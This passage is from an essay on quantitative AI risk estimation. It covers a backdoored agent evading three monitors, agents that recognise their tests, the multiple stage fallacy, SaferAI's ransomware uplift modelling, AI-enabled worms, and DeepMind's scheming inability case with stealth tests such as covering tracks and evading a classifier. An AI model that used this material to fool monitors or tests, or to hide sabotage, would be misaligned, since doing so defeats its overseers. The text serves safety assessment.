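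The network also shows how one observation should change the other estimates. Before any trial, the chance that a given monitor misses an attempt is 18%. If the first monitor misses, the chance of hidden ability rises from 10% to 50%, and the chance that the second also misses rises to 50%. If both miss, the chance of hidden ability rises to 90%, and the chance that the third misses rises to 82%. Multiplying 0.18, 0.50 and 0.82 gives the 7.4% in the table. Using 18% for all three monitors was a mistake because the product rule requires each probability to take the earlier misses into account.

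A common cause can affect whole links as well as the barriers within one link. If the agent had recognised its tests as tests, the company would have put the four backdoor figures at 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and the risk at 18%. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that this happened. In a network, "the agent recognised the tests" would be a node with arrows to capability, propensity and evasion, and the risk would be

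0.9 × 0.15% + 0.1 × 18% ≈ 1.9%

An assessor might instead allow for the same 10% separately at each link, raising capability to 0.36, propensity to 0.095 and evasion to 0.26. The combined estimate is then only 0.44%, because it does not account for the three links getting worse together.

The main drawback is that someone has to fill in the tables, often without data. A network also includes only the common causes its builders thought of. But leaving out an arrow assumes that two things don't directly affect each other, and a reviewer can at least see that assumption in the diagram and challenge it.

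### Uncertain estimates

The calculations so far treat 0.3, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.2 as exact. Suppose instead that each is an estimate equally likely to be too high or too low, and that the assessors are 90% sure the true value is within a factor of three of it. For propensity, that range is 1.7% to 15%.

This uncertainty raises the expected risk, because a true value three times the estimate adds more risk than a true value one third of the estimate removes. If the true propensity were equally likely to be 1.7% or 15%, the average would be 8.3%, well above the middle guess of 5%. The average matters because it determines how many disasters to expect. Among many companies with the same estimates but different true risks, the few with very high risks would account for most of the successful backdoors.

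Analysts often describe this kind of uncertainty with a *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The spread of each estimate, σ, is then ln 3 / 1.645, or about 0.67, since 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. If the four errors are independent, their variances add:

total variance = 4 × 0.668² ≈ 1.78

mean / median = e^(1.78 / 2) ≈ 2.4

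The expected risk is therefore about 2.4 × 0.15%, or 0.37%. The 90% interval for the product runs from about 0.02% to 1.35%, a factor of nine either side of 0.15%. The factor is nine rather than 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) because some of the errors will probably cancel out. If one mistaken belief had pushed all four estimates in the same direction, the errors would not cancel, and the true risk could be as high as about 8%.

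The multiplier of 2.4 is slightly too high for this example because a lognormal distribution allows probabilities above 1. For instance, three times the 0.5 for opportunity would be 1.5. Assessors also need to say whether their figures are averages or middle guesses. If the four numbers were already averages and their errors were independent, the product would need no adjustment.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith's estimate of existential risk from AI ranged from about 1% to 40%, which shows how much such uncertainty can matter. Carlsmith notes that drawing random values for each premise narrows this range somewhat but misses some of the correlations between premises. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

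### When the risk model is wrong

Even a careful calculation gives the probability of harm only on the assumption that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the chance that it isn't. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the backdoor model is seriously wrong, and that the risk would be 10% if so. Then

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

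= 0.0015 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0064

The risk rises from 0.15% to 0.64%, and more than three quarters of it comes from the possibility that the risk model is wrong. If the company first allows for uncertainty in the four estimates, the risk rises from 0.37% to 0.85%. Better monitoring can't bring the total below 0.5% unless it also reduces the risk in the case where the risk model is wrong.

The effect is much larger for tiny risks. Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the real probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times higher than reported.

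Error rates in other fields are a reason to take such flaws seriously. The paper cites a statistical analysis which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Audits of working spreadsheets have found errors in nearly nine out of ten. These figures don't measure how often AI risk models are wrong, but 5% looks optimistic for a new kind of model that nobody has checked against past catastrophes.

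Ord and colleagues suggest looking for flaws separately in the theory, the model and the calculations. In the backdoor case, the theory might be that an agent has a stable tendency to attempt sabotage and that tests can measure it. The model is the chain of four links. The calculations are the easiest to check, but a slip in a formula can still ruin the result. An unlisted pathway is a flaw in the model, so an assessor who has already added a separate allowance for unlisted pathways should not count it again here.

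Doubt about an argument can lower a moderate estimate of risk as easily as raise it. But if the argument puts the risk at one in a billion, the true figure can't be much lower, though it could be much higher.

Any check on the argument could also be flawed, so the doubt never disappears. Ord and colleagues accept this, but point out that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If an outside team reaches the same conclusion by a different method that also has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both arguments are wrong is 0.25%. If the risk is 10% when both are wrong, the possibility of error adds 0.025 percentage points to the estimated risk, rather than the 0.5 points it adds with one argument. This reduction depends on the two arguments being independent.

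### Several arguments for one claim

Engineers have long built critical systems from two different designs, hoping they won't both fail at once. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood ask whether different arguments can similarly protect against human error. An argument that combines several different lines of reasoning is called "multi-legged".

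Combining evidence for a single claim requires different arithmetic from combining links. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) distinguishes conjunctive arguments, which need every premise to be true, from "fusion" arguments, in which several sources of evidence bear on the same claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give rules for these and other cases. The table applies the rules to two claims held with 95% and 90% confidence.

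| How the claims support the conclusion | Rule | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 85.5% |
| It needs both, and their dependence is unknown | Add the doubts | At least 85% |
| Each supports it separately, and they are independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.5% |
| Each supports it separately, and their dependence is unknown | Take the higher confidence | At least 95% |
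| They cover different parts of it, with weights of 60% and 40% | Take the weighted average | 93% |

The same two figures can thus leave a doubt of 15% or 0.5%, so an assessor has to decide what kind of argument they are assessing before calculating. The range also widens quickly when the arguments are weak. For two claims each held with 49% confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate a combined confidence of 74% if the claims are independent. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

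To allow for doubt about independence, they multiply the combined figure by their confidence that the two arguments are independent. If that confidence is 90%, the 99.5% falls to about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from the stronger argument alone. This seems too harsh, because a lack of independence would not by itself undermine the stronger argument. If the assessor instead uses 95% for the case where the arguments are not independent, the result is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

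Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a Bayesian network to study how much confidence a second line of argument adds. In their imaginary example, the chance of the software failing each time it was needed had to be below one in 1,000. One argument rested on 4,602 tests without a failure. It depended on the "oracle", the means of judging whether each result was correct. The other was a mathematical proof that the program matched its specification, which would mean little if the specification was wrong. A wrong specification could also lead to a wrong oracle, so the two arguments could fail together.

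With one set of assumptions, either line alone left a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together left 4.5%. That is a large improvement, though multiplying the doubts would have given 1.4%. The improvement also depended on favourable assumptions. The specification and the oracle were both wrong in 10% of cases, but if they had been independent, the figure would have been 17.5%.

In another example, each was 80% likely to be correct, but both were wrong in 10% of cases, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The proof alone left 12% doubt, and the tests alone left 7.4%. Together they left 6.2%, so the proof added very little to the tests.

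When errors in the specification and the oracle were very strongly linked, a successful proof could even lower confidence. Littlewood and Wright had cautiously assumed that a program would always pass when checked against a wrong specification. This made a pass more likely if the specification was wrong, so a pass was evidence that it was. A wrong specification suggested a wrong oracle, which made the 4,602 clean tests less trustworthy. Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether this would happen with real experts and real systems.

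Something similar could plausibly happen with AI models. If a model that recognises tests behaves better in them than an honest model does, a perfect score on a behavioural audit makes it more likely that the model recognised the audit. It may then have recognised the capability tests too, so the perfect score could weaken the case for safety. A company would do better to pair the audit with evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour in tests, such as records of what the model has done at work.

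### The multiple stage fallacy

Some critics think that dividing a path into stages is misleading. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate, and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to about 2% overall. After Trump had passed the first four, prediction markets put his chance of passing the last two at 74%, while Silver's method implied 25%.

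The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this example to describe what he called the "multiple stage fallacy", which usually combines three mistakes. When people estimate the probability of a stage, they fail to assume that the earlier stages have happened, or don't adjust their estimate enough for that assumption. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so adding enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky advised against the method altogether.

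Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that the estimate was conditional at every stage, that the alternative routes people had suggested were much less likely, and that it would take more examples to show that the method is a fallacy. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

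Carlsmith's report has been the main test case in AI. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticised it in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) and gave his own figures, which were quick guesses. Each premise below assumes the ones above it. "Advanced AI" means systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power.

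| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building advanced AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Versions that don't seek power against their makers' wishes are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
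| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 69% |

Soares argued that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages, the combined probability tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. This gives about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between them. Also, if the first few surprising stages come true, there is probably an underlying reason that will make the later stages much more likely too.

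Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by also dividing the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. That agreement is weak evidence, because Carlsmith deliberately made the two versions consistent. Carlsmith also restated the argument in terms of survival, which came to about 95%. Soares replied that this version still treated one thing going right as enough for survival. Someone could equally divide survival into several things that must all go right. For example, if survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), its chance is only 22.5%.

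In replies printed alongside the criticism, Carlsmith said that some events really do require many conditions. The chance of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack is tiny however one describes it. The skill is in finding how many conditions an argument really has. If one underlying factor links several premises, such as a candidate being a very good campaigner, it should become a premise itself, just as one would add a common cause to a Bayesian network. Carlsmith also objected that Soares's survival argument depends on people really needing all three things, which is far from certain. But Carlsmith partly accepted the criticism of the fifth premise and considered raising its probability, because a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from AI may be much closer to losing control entirely.

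A blogger called Bentham's Bulldog later estimated a 2.6% chance of extinction or permanent loss of human power from misaligned AI, using five stages, each explicitly conditional on the earlier ones. Max Harms, also of MIRI, objected that calling an estimate conditional doesn't guarantee that its author has really imagined the earlier stages coming true. Harms showed that the method can also overstate the risk. If someone divides the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a modest 99% chance of surviving each one, the result is a 63% chance of extinction.

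The critics are right about the mistakes, but the mistakes don't invalidate the product rule, which is a theorem. They are also easier to find in a staged estimate, where other people can see each figure, than in a single overall guess, which can hide the conditions it depends on. For the backdoor, a sensible check would be to estimate the risk directly before looking at the product, then work out which link explains any difference. The company could also ask what it would believe about its agent after catching it attempting sabotage. If the company would then distrust its capability tests and monitors, the original 0.2 for evasion was probably too low.

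### Numbers or words

An assessor could instead grade each link in words, as toxicologists do. AI companies often describe risk in similar terms. Grading in words avoids false precision, and people can attach reasons to a grade that a number would leave out. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argued that confidence in a safety case can't be reduced to a single measurement, and that reviewers should consider the positive evidence, the objections and the remaining doubts separately.

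Verbal grades are hard to combine across links, however. Suppose "low" means a chance of between 1% and 10%. A path with four low links then has a probability of between one in 100 million and one in 10,000, and no verbal rule can determine where in that range it falls. A common rule gives the whole path the grade of its least likely link, but a path with one low link then gets the same grade as a path with four. Words also hide dependence between links. Three monitors that each "seldom" miss an attack sound very reassuring, whether 0.6% of attacks get past all three or 7.4% do. Paté-Cornell regards the failure to account for dependence as perhaps the most serious weakness of verbal assessments, along with the difficulty of using them to compare risks.

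Verbal and numerical estimates of risk have both contributed to disasters. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers worried about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the danger. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, reviewers first examine the logic of a safety case and the objections to it, and only then put numbers on the remaining doubt. They use the numbers mainly for comparisons, such as judging whether another test is worth its cost.

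That seems a suitable role for the backdoor figures too. The company's 0.15% becomes 0.37%, 0.64% or 1.9% depending on which correction it applies, and no one could defend the exact value of any of them. But the calculations show that a fourth monitor of the same kind would achieve little, while finding out whether the agent recognised its tests could change the estimate more than tenfold.

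## Estimating misuse damage from test scores

Cybercrime leaves far more evidence than sabotage by AI agents, because criminals attack companies every day, and victims, police and security firms publish some of the results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses such records to estimate how much damage attackers do in a year and how much AI adds. AI adds damage through *uplift*, the increase in an attacker's success, speed or reach that a model provides.

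The team, based mainly at SaferAI, wants to replace a cruder practice. AI companies usually set a threshold for a dangerous capability and add safeguards once a model's test scores cross it. This never measures the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it. The alternative, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, has six steps:

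1. Choose scenarios that represent the area of risk.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the yearly damage without AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score.
6. Combine the factors by simulation.

### Choosing and dividing the scenarios

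A scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Murray and colleagues' example categories allow 560 combinations. They dropped near-duplicates, attacks in which AI would hardly help, and unrealistic combinations such as hobbyists attacking a power grid. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past.

The nine remaining scenarios range from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a leading state's cyber unit stealing weapon designs. Two pairs of scenarios differ mainly in the size of the victim: ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity suppliers. Murray and colleagues included these pairs to see whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger targets.

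Every scenario has the same four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

They then divide the probability of success into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 categories. They include a stage only if failing at it would stop the attack. Each stage's probability is conditional on success at the stage before, as the product rule requires.

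### Ransomware without AI

In the small-business ransomware scenario, a group of about ten criminals with around $1 million in resources attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The group copies the victim's data, encrypts the originals, and demands money to restore them and keep the copies private.

To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues assumed that about 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware from the main suppliers, and that about 200 of these are groups of the right size. They assumed that 40% of the 200 attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those break in through flaws in internet-facing software. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

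There is no good count of failed attacks, so they estimated attempts in three ways. A group's working hours would allow about 150 a year. Dividing known successes by an assumed success rate of 10% gave 350. Keeping the members paid and motivated would take 400 at the same success rate. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

The stages then gave a lower success rate than the one they had assumed:

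| Stage | What the attackers must do | Most likely chance of success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Get into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution | Run their own code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery | Find the important systems | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection | Gather valuable files | 90% | 75–95% |
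| Command and control | Stay in contact with their software | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | Copy the files out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact | Encrypt the victim's data | 80% | 60–90% |

Two preparatory stages count as certain because no attempt begins without them. The nine percentages multiply to 6.4%. Using that rate instead of 10% would have put the second and third estimates of attempts above 500, so the choice of 200 relies heavily on the estimate from working hours.

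A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, averaging $550,000, which adds $165,000 per successful attack. The result is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues checked this against known ransom payments. Their figures imply that each gang member brings in about $210,000 a year. If all of the roughly 3,000 people they assume to be in the trade brought in that much, ransoms would total about $600 million. Chainalysis, a firm that tracks cryptocurrency, counted $813 million in 2024. The totals are close for such rough inputs, but the comparison tests only the ransom estimate, and recovery costs make up four fifths of the damage.

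### From a test score to a new estimate

Murray and colleagues considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most, often because they used multiple-choice questions or needed another AI model to grade the answers. They kept Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition exercises, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. They ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and picked a few spaced along that ranking.

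For each of these tasks, experts imagined that it was the hardest one an AI model could reliably do. They then estimated, for example, how likely a criminal group with full use of that model would be to break into a small company's network. Their answers map test scores to risk, so in principle anyone can look up the risk from a new AI model using its test score.

In practice, AI models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench agent that Murray and colleagues knew of had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, counting from the easiest. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the agent as able to do the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks. They call the procedure imperfect. They also note that the BountyBench leaderboard lacked results for newer models,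 so their figures for "current" AI were probably too low even in October 2025.

### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each estimate, the specialists gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. After an online discussion led by experienced forecasters, they estimated everything again. The human panel covered only the small-business scenario, because that scenario alone needed 50 estimates per person in each round, for ten factors at five levels of AI ability.

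For all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues also had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

In the scenario they both assessed, the simulated experts and the human panel largely agreed about probabilities. The simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of groups or the cost of an attack, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. Two gaps of that size multiplied together make an elevenfold difference, and the human panel's estimate of how much AI would increase the total damage was much larger, in places by more than a factor of ten.

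Neither the human experts nor the simulated ones are a reliable standard. One human expert's figure for AI-assisted attacks was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI model that could do harder tasks, though they had been told it could do all the easier ones too. Their answers also varied less than the human experts' did, perhaps because all five simulated experts came from the same AI model. The other eight scenarios have no human figures for comparison, and if the same gap exists there, the published results are too low.

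### The resulting distribution

In each run, the simulation draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies the values. The figures below use 100,000 runs. Using a single expert per run preserves the dependence between factors, since someone who expects AI to help a lot at one stage may well expect it to help at others.

The table uses the simulated experts' figures for the small-business scenario. The results in the upper part come from multiplying the most likely values together, as in the $102 million calculation. Those in the lower part come from the simulation.

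| | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that completes both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $0.8m | $0.91m | $0.95m |
| Product | $102m | about $260m | about $590m |
| Simulation: most likely damage | – | $103m | $196m |
| Simulation: 90% range | – | $9m to $1.7bn | $30m to $2.9bn |

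The $103 million from the simulation and the $102 million baseline are different kinds of figure, so their similarity doesn't show that AI makes no difference. An attack needs every stage to succeed, so a low draw at one or two stages makes the whole product small, and the most likely product is much smaller than the product of the most likely values. In the October 2025 column, the simulation's most likely chance of success is 1.6%, compared with 11% in the table. The simple products are roughly comparable, and they suggest that AI multiplied the damage by about two and a half.

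The range matters more than any of these central figures. It runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a difference of about 200 times, and no single factor accounts for most of the uncertainty.

#### What drives the increase

To divide the credit for an increase among the four factors, Murray and colleagues use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

share of factor i = log(gain in factor i) / sum of the absolute log gains

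If damage rises eightfold because three factors each double, each factor accounts for a third of the increase. By the same method, the chance of success in the simple products above accounts for about 60% of the increase for the AI of October 2025. For AI that completes both benchmarks, the chance of success accounts for a little under half and the number of groups for a third. Using the human panel's figures might well raise the share due to the quantities, since the panel expected much more uplift in those.

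No factor dominated across the nine scenarios, although the number of attempts was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks would attract more police attention and require more infrastructure. Existing AI gave the greatest uplift to amateur invoice fraud, because it can write convincing personal emails and research victims. Otherwise, AI showed no clear pattern of helping weaker or stronger attackers more. The paired scenarios gave little sign that ransomware groups would move on to larger companies. More attackers targeted large electricity suppliers as AI improved, but successful attacks on them rose less than those on small ones.

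In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell when attackers used the AI of October 2025. The simulated experts raised the possibility that the tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average. At least part of the fall therefore comes from the method, and a company shouldn't take it as evidence that AI makes these attacks less dangerous.

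### A model built around one bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), studied a rarer and more destructive attack in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Halstead and Righetti consider worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on many machines. They estimate that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage, and that worse versions could have caused around $100 billion.

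Halstead and Righetti identify the main bottleneck as the ability to write what they call "elite exploits", programs that take over widely used software without the victim doing anything. Part of the evidence is that in April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits of this kind developed by the US National Security Agency, and within two months attackers had used them in both worms. Most of the experts and forecasters Halstead and Righetti consulted agreed that the other steps are much easier, often by a factor of ten or more. Attackers' willingness seems less of an obstacle, since individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, when computers were easier to infect.

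The calculation has fewer parts than SaferAI's. For each of five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, it multiplies the chance that the class is able to launch a worm by the chance that someone in it would be willing to. If the results are p₁ to p₅, then

P(at least one attack in a year) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying this by the damage gives the expected loss. The calculation counts only the first major attack, because that attack might lead to better defences or inspire imitators.

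Halstead and Righetti then suppose a study has found that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They also assume that anyone can download the model and use it without safeguards. Under these assumptions, the expected damage from the first worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. When they asked people to estimate the overall risk directly, without the formula, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median estimate of the expected damage from all worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

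The agreement between the two methods is some reassurance that the formula hasn't left out something large. But the methods are not independent, because the survey respondents had read a shortened version of the report that omitted its authors' probabilities. The survey was also small: eight experts and 13 forecasters answered the first round, and only four of those experts answered the second.

The formula's answer could be too low because it simplifies by treating everyone in a class as equally able, so either all moderately skilled hackers can write the exploit or none can. Suppose a quarter of these hackers could write it, and 20 of them were willing to release a worm. The formula would give at most a 25% chance of an attack from this class. If ability varied independently from person to person, the chance that at least one of the 20 could write the exploit would be 1 − 0.75²⁰, or more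 than 99%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate factor for the number of attackers might have been better.

#### Test results as evidence

Halstead and Righetti argue that without a model of the path to harm, nobody can tell whether a weak test score means that an AI model is safe or a strong one means that it is too dangerous. In the ransomware scenario, an AI model that does better at one stage still leaves attackers with eight others to complete, so a rise from 60% to 77% at initial access increases the damage by only about 28%. Scores are easier to interpret when the path has a bottleneck. With worms, the lack of one ability is holding back many willing attackers, so a test of that ability is strong evidence about the whole pathway. They conclude that AI companies should test for that ability and consider safeguards if a model has it.

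Their hypothetical result also needs less interpretation than a benchmark score. It comes from an *uplift study*, which compares what people can do with and without AI, so it directly measures how many attackers could perform the crucial step. A SaferAI expert has to estimate a criminal group's chances against a real company from a competition exercise, and then do the same for nine other factors.

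### Benchmarks as a substitute for attacks

Some of the factors have little to do with either SaferAI benchmark. Cybench is the proxy for ransom negotiation because some of its tasks involve cryptography, and better encryption might give the criminals more leverage. Many of the human experts found it hard to draw conclusions about extortion from Cybench, and the simulated experts described a severe mismatch between technical skill and the psychology of negotiation. Murray and colleagues accept that neither benchmark is ideal here. The mismatch for negotiation has little effect on the total, because if AI doubled the share of victims who pay, from 30% to 60%, the damage per attack would rise by only about 20%.

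The number of attackers is a bigger concern. Some human experts thought that the hardest barrier to entering the ransomware trade isn't technical. LockBit, once the leading supplier, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims take a threat more seriously if they recognise the name of the group making it. A hacking score provides almost no evidence about whether newcomers can overcome either obstacle. The number of groups also has no upper limit, unlike a probability, so a poor guess can distort the result much more.

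Murray and colleagues still used benchmarks for practical reasons. Their methodology paper describes uplift studies and red teaming as the most comprehensive evidence, but these are expensive, apply only to the AI model tested, and soon go out of date. Reports of real incidents were too scarce for statistics. Benchmarks are cheap to repeat, and experts can use them to imagine AI models that don't exist yet. They plan to add the richer indicators as testing improves and more incidents come to light, and to use several tests for each factor. Using several tests would help most where one test covers several stages, as an attack on a whole simulated network does.

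Strong AI models can also outgrow a benchmark. Murray and colleagues chose only tests on which the best models still scored well below the maximum, because a test that every strong model passes can't distinguish between them. But Cybench was already becoming less useful when they used it. GPT-4o had solved 12.5% of its tasks in 2024, and by late 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55% of those it attempted. Once an AI model completes the hardest task, it gets the figures in the last column of the table, and so does every more capable model. The estimate can't rise any further, so a company that kept using it would see the same estimate while the real risk grew. The benchmarks need replacing before that point, and each replacement requires a new set of expert estimates.

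### Uncertain baselines and missing defenders

The baseline is also hard to estimate, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations. Even basic figures differ between sources. The share of victims who pay is about 30% in two sources, while a survey by the security company Sophos found that 56% had paid and recovered their data. Murray and colleagues respond by using wide ranges and an expert review of each scenario. They tested the review process by giving one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning, and the reviewer objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer was paying attention, but it is weaker evidence that reviewers would notice an honest mistake that most people in the field share. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that seeing a finished estimate may bias a reviewer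 towards it.

Neither team's estimate accounts for defenders who use AI to improve security. Murray and colleagues reply that attackers will probably adopt AI faster, and that a later version could add defences. The omission could matter more for worms, because the same ability that helps an attacker find a flaw can help a company find and repair it. Halstead and Righetti asked what would happen if trusted defenders had the AI model four months before everyone else. The median respondents expected less risk, but they disagreed about how much, and several doubted that four months would be enough.

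Both teams also assume that attackers can use the AI model's full abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that attackers get past the model's safeguards. They left it out because people could still get past the safeguards on even the most advanced models.

The SaferAI method is better suited to common crimes than to catastrophes. Its experts describe their uncertainty about average damage, which can understate the contribution of rare, enormous attacks, so Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those separately. Adding up the nine scenarios doesn't give the total risk from cyberattacks, because each covers only a narrow type of attack. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now, and see more value in using them for comparisons, such as judging which stage most needs a better defence.

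### Checking the forecasts against real attacks

An advantage of numerical forecasts is that events can prove them wrong. Murray and colleagues propose checking a risk model against yearly losses. If the model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and losses don't change, it probably contains a mistake. In December 2025 there was too little data on damage from AI-assisted attacks to do this, so the comparison with ransom payments tested only the baseline.

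Predictions of smaller increases will be hard to check even with more data. The average ransom in Sophos's surveys rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in a later one. A 2.5-fold increase, like the one in the table, could be indistinguishable from such swings. The ransomware scenario also covers only about ten groups, whereas published losses cover ransomware as a whole. A better test would count how often attackers succeed at a particular stage, with and without AI, but victims and security firms rarely release the data this would require.

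The worm estimates for 2026 are conditional on AI having reached a certain ability, so a year without a major worm would not refute them unless AI had reached it. In the survey, the median expert expected AI to reach that ability in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Then Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, and AI models became much better at writing exploits. Halstead and Righetti did not think the condition had been met, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they found it hard to rule out that such a version would meet it, and they now think both dates are too late.

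## Arguing that a necessary ability is missing

In the worm estimate, a shortage of one ability held back many willing attackers. An inability argument also depends on finding a bottleneck, but its purpose is to rule out the harm.

The most detailed public example concerns *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind, argued that a model that fails their tests is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming when people use it inside the company. They applied this argument to the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

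### The case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The argument has two premises. The first is that a scheming model needs two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one or both. If H stands for severe harm through scheming, S for sufficient stealth and A for sufficient awareness, the argument is

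H requires both S and A

S is absent, or A is absent

Therefore H cannot happen

The form is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute a premise. The developer can also be wrong about one of the two abilities and the conclusion will still hold. If an assessor is 95% sure that the model lacks stealth and 95% sure that it lacks awareness, and the two doubts are independent, the chance that the model has both abilities is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

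The stealth requirement comes from a comparison with employees. Phuong and colleagues reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. They appealed to expert consensus to justify the awareness requirement.

DeepMind researchers then ran five tests of stealth and eleven of awareness. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) examined how much each test contributes.

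| Tests | What the model has to do | Reviewers' view |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth: covering tracks | Find a chance to act subversively, then remove the traces | Among the most informative |
| Stealth: classifier evasion | Phrase prohibited content so that a monitor misses it | Among the most informative |
| Stealth: strategic rule-breaking | Follow a covert strategy through a long task | Limited, because poor planning would also explain failure |
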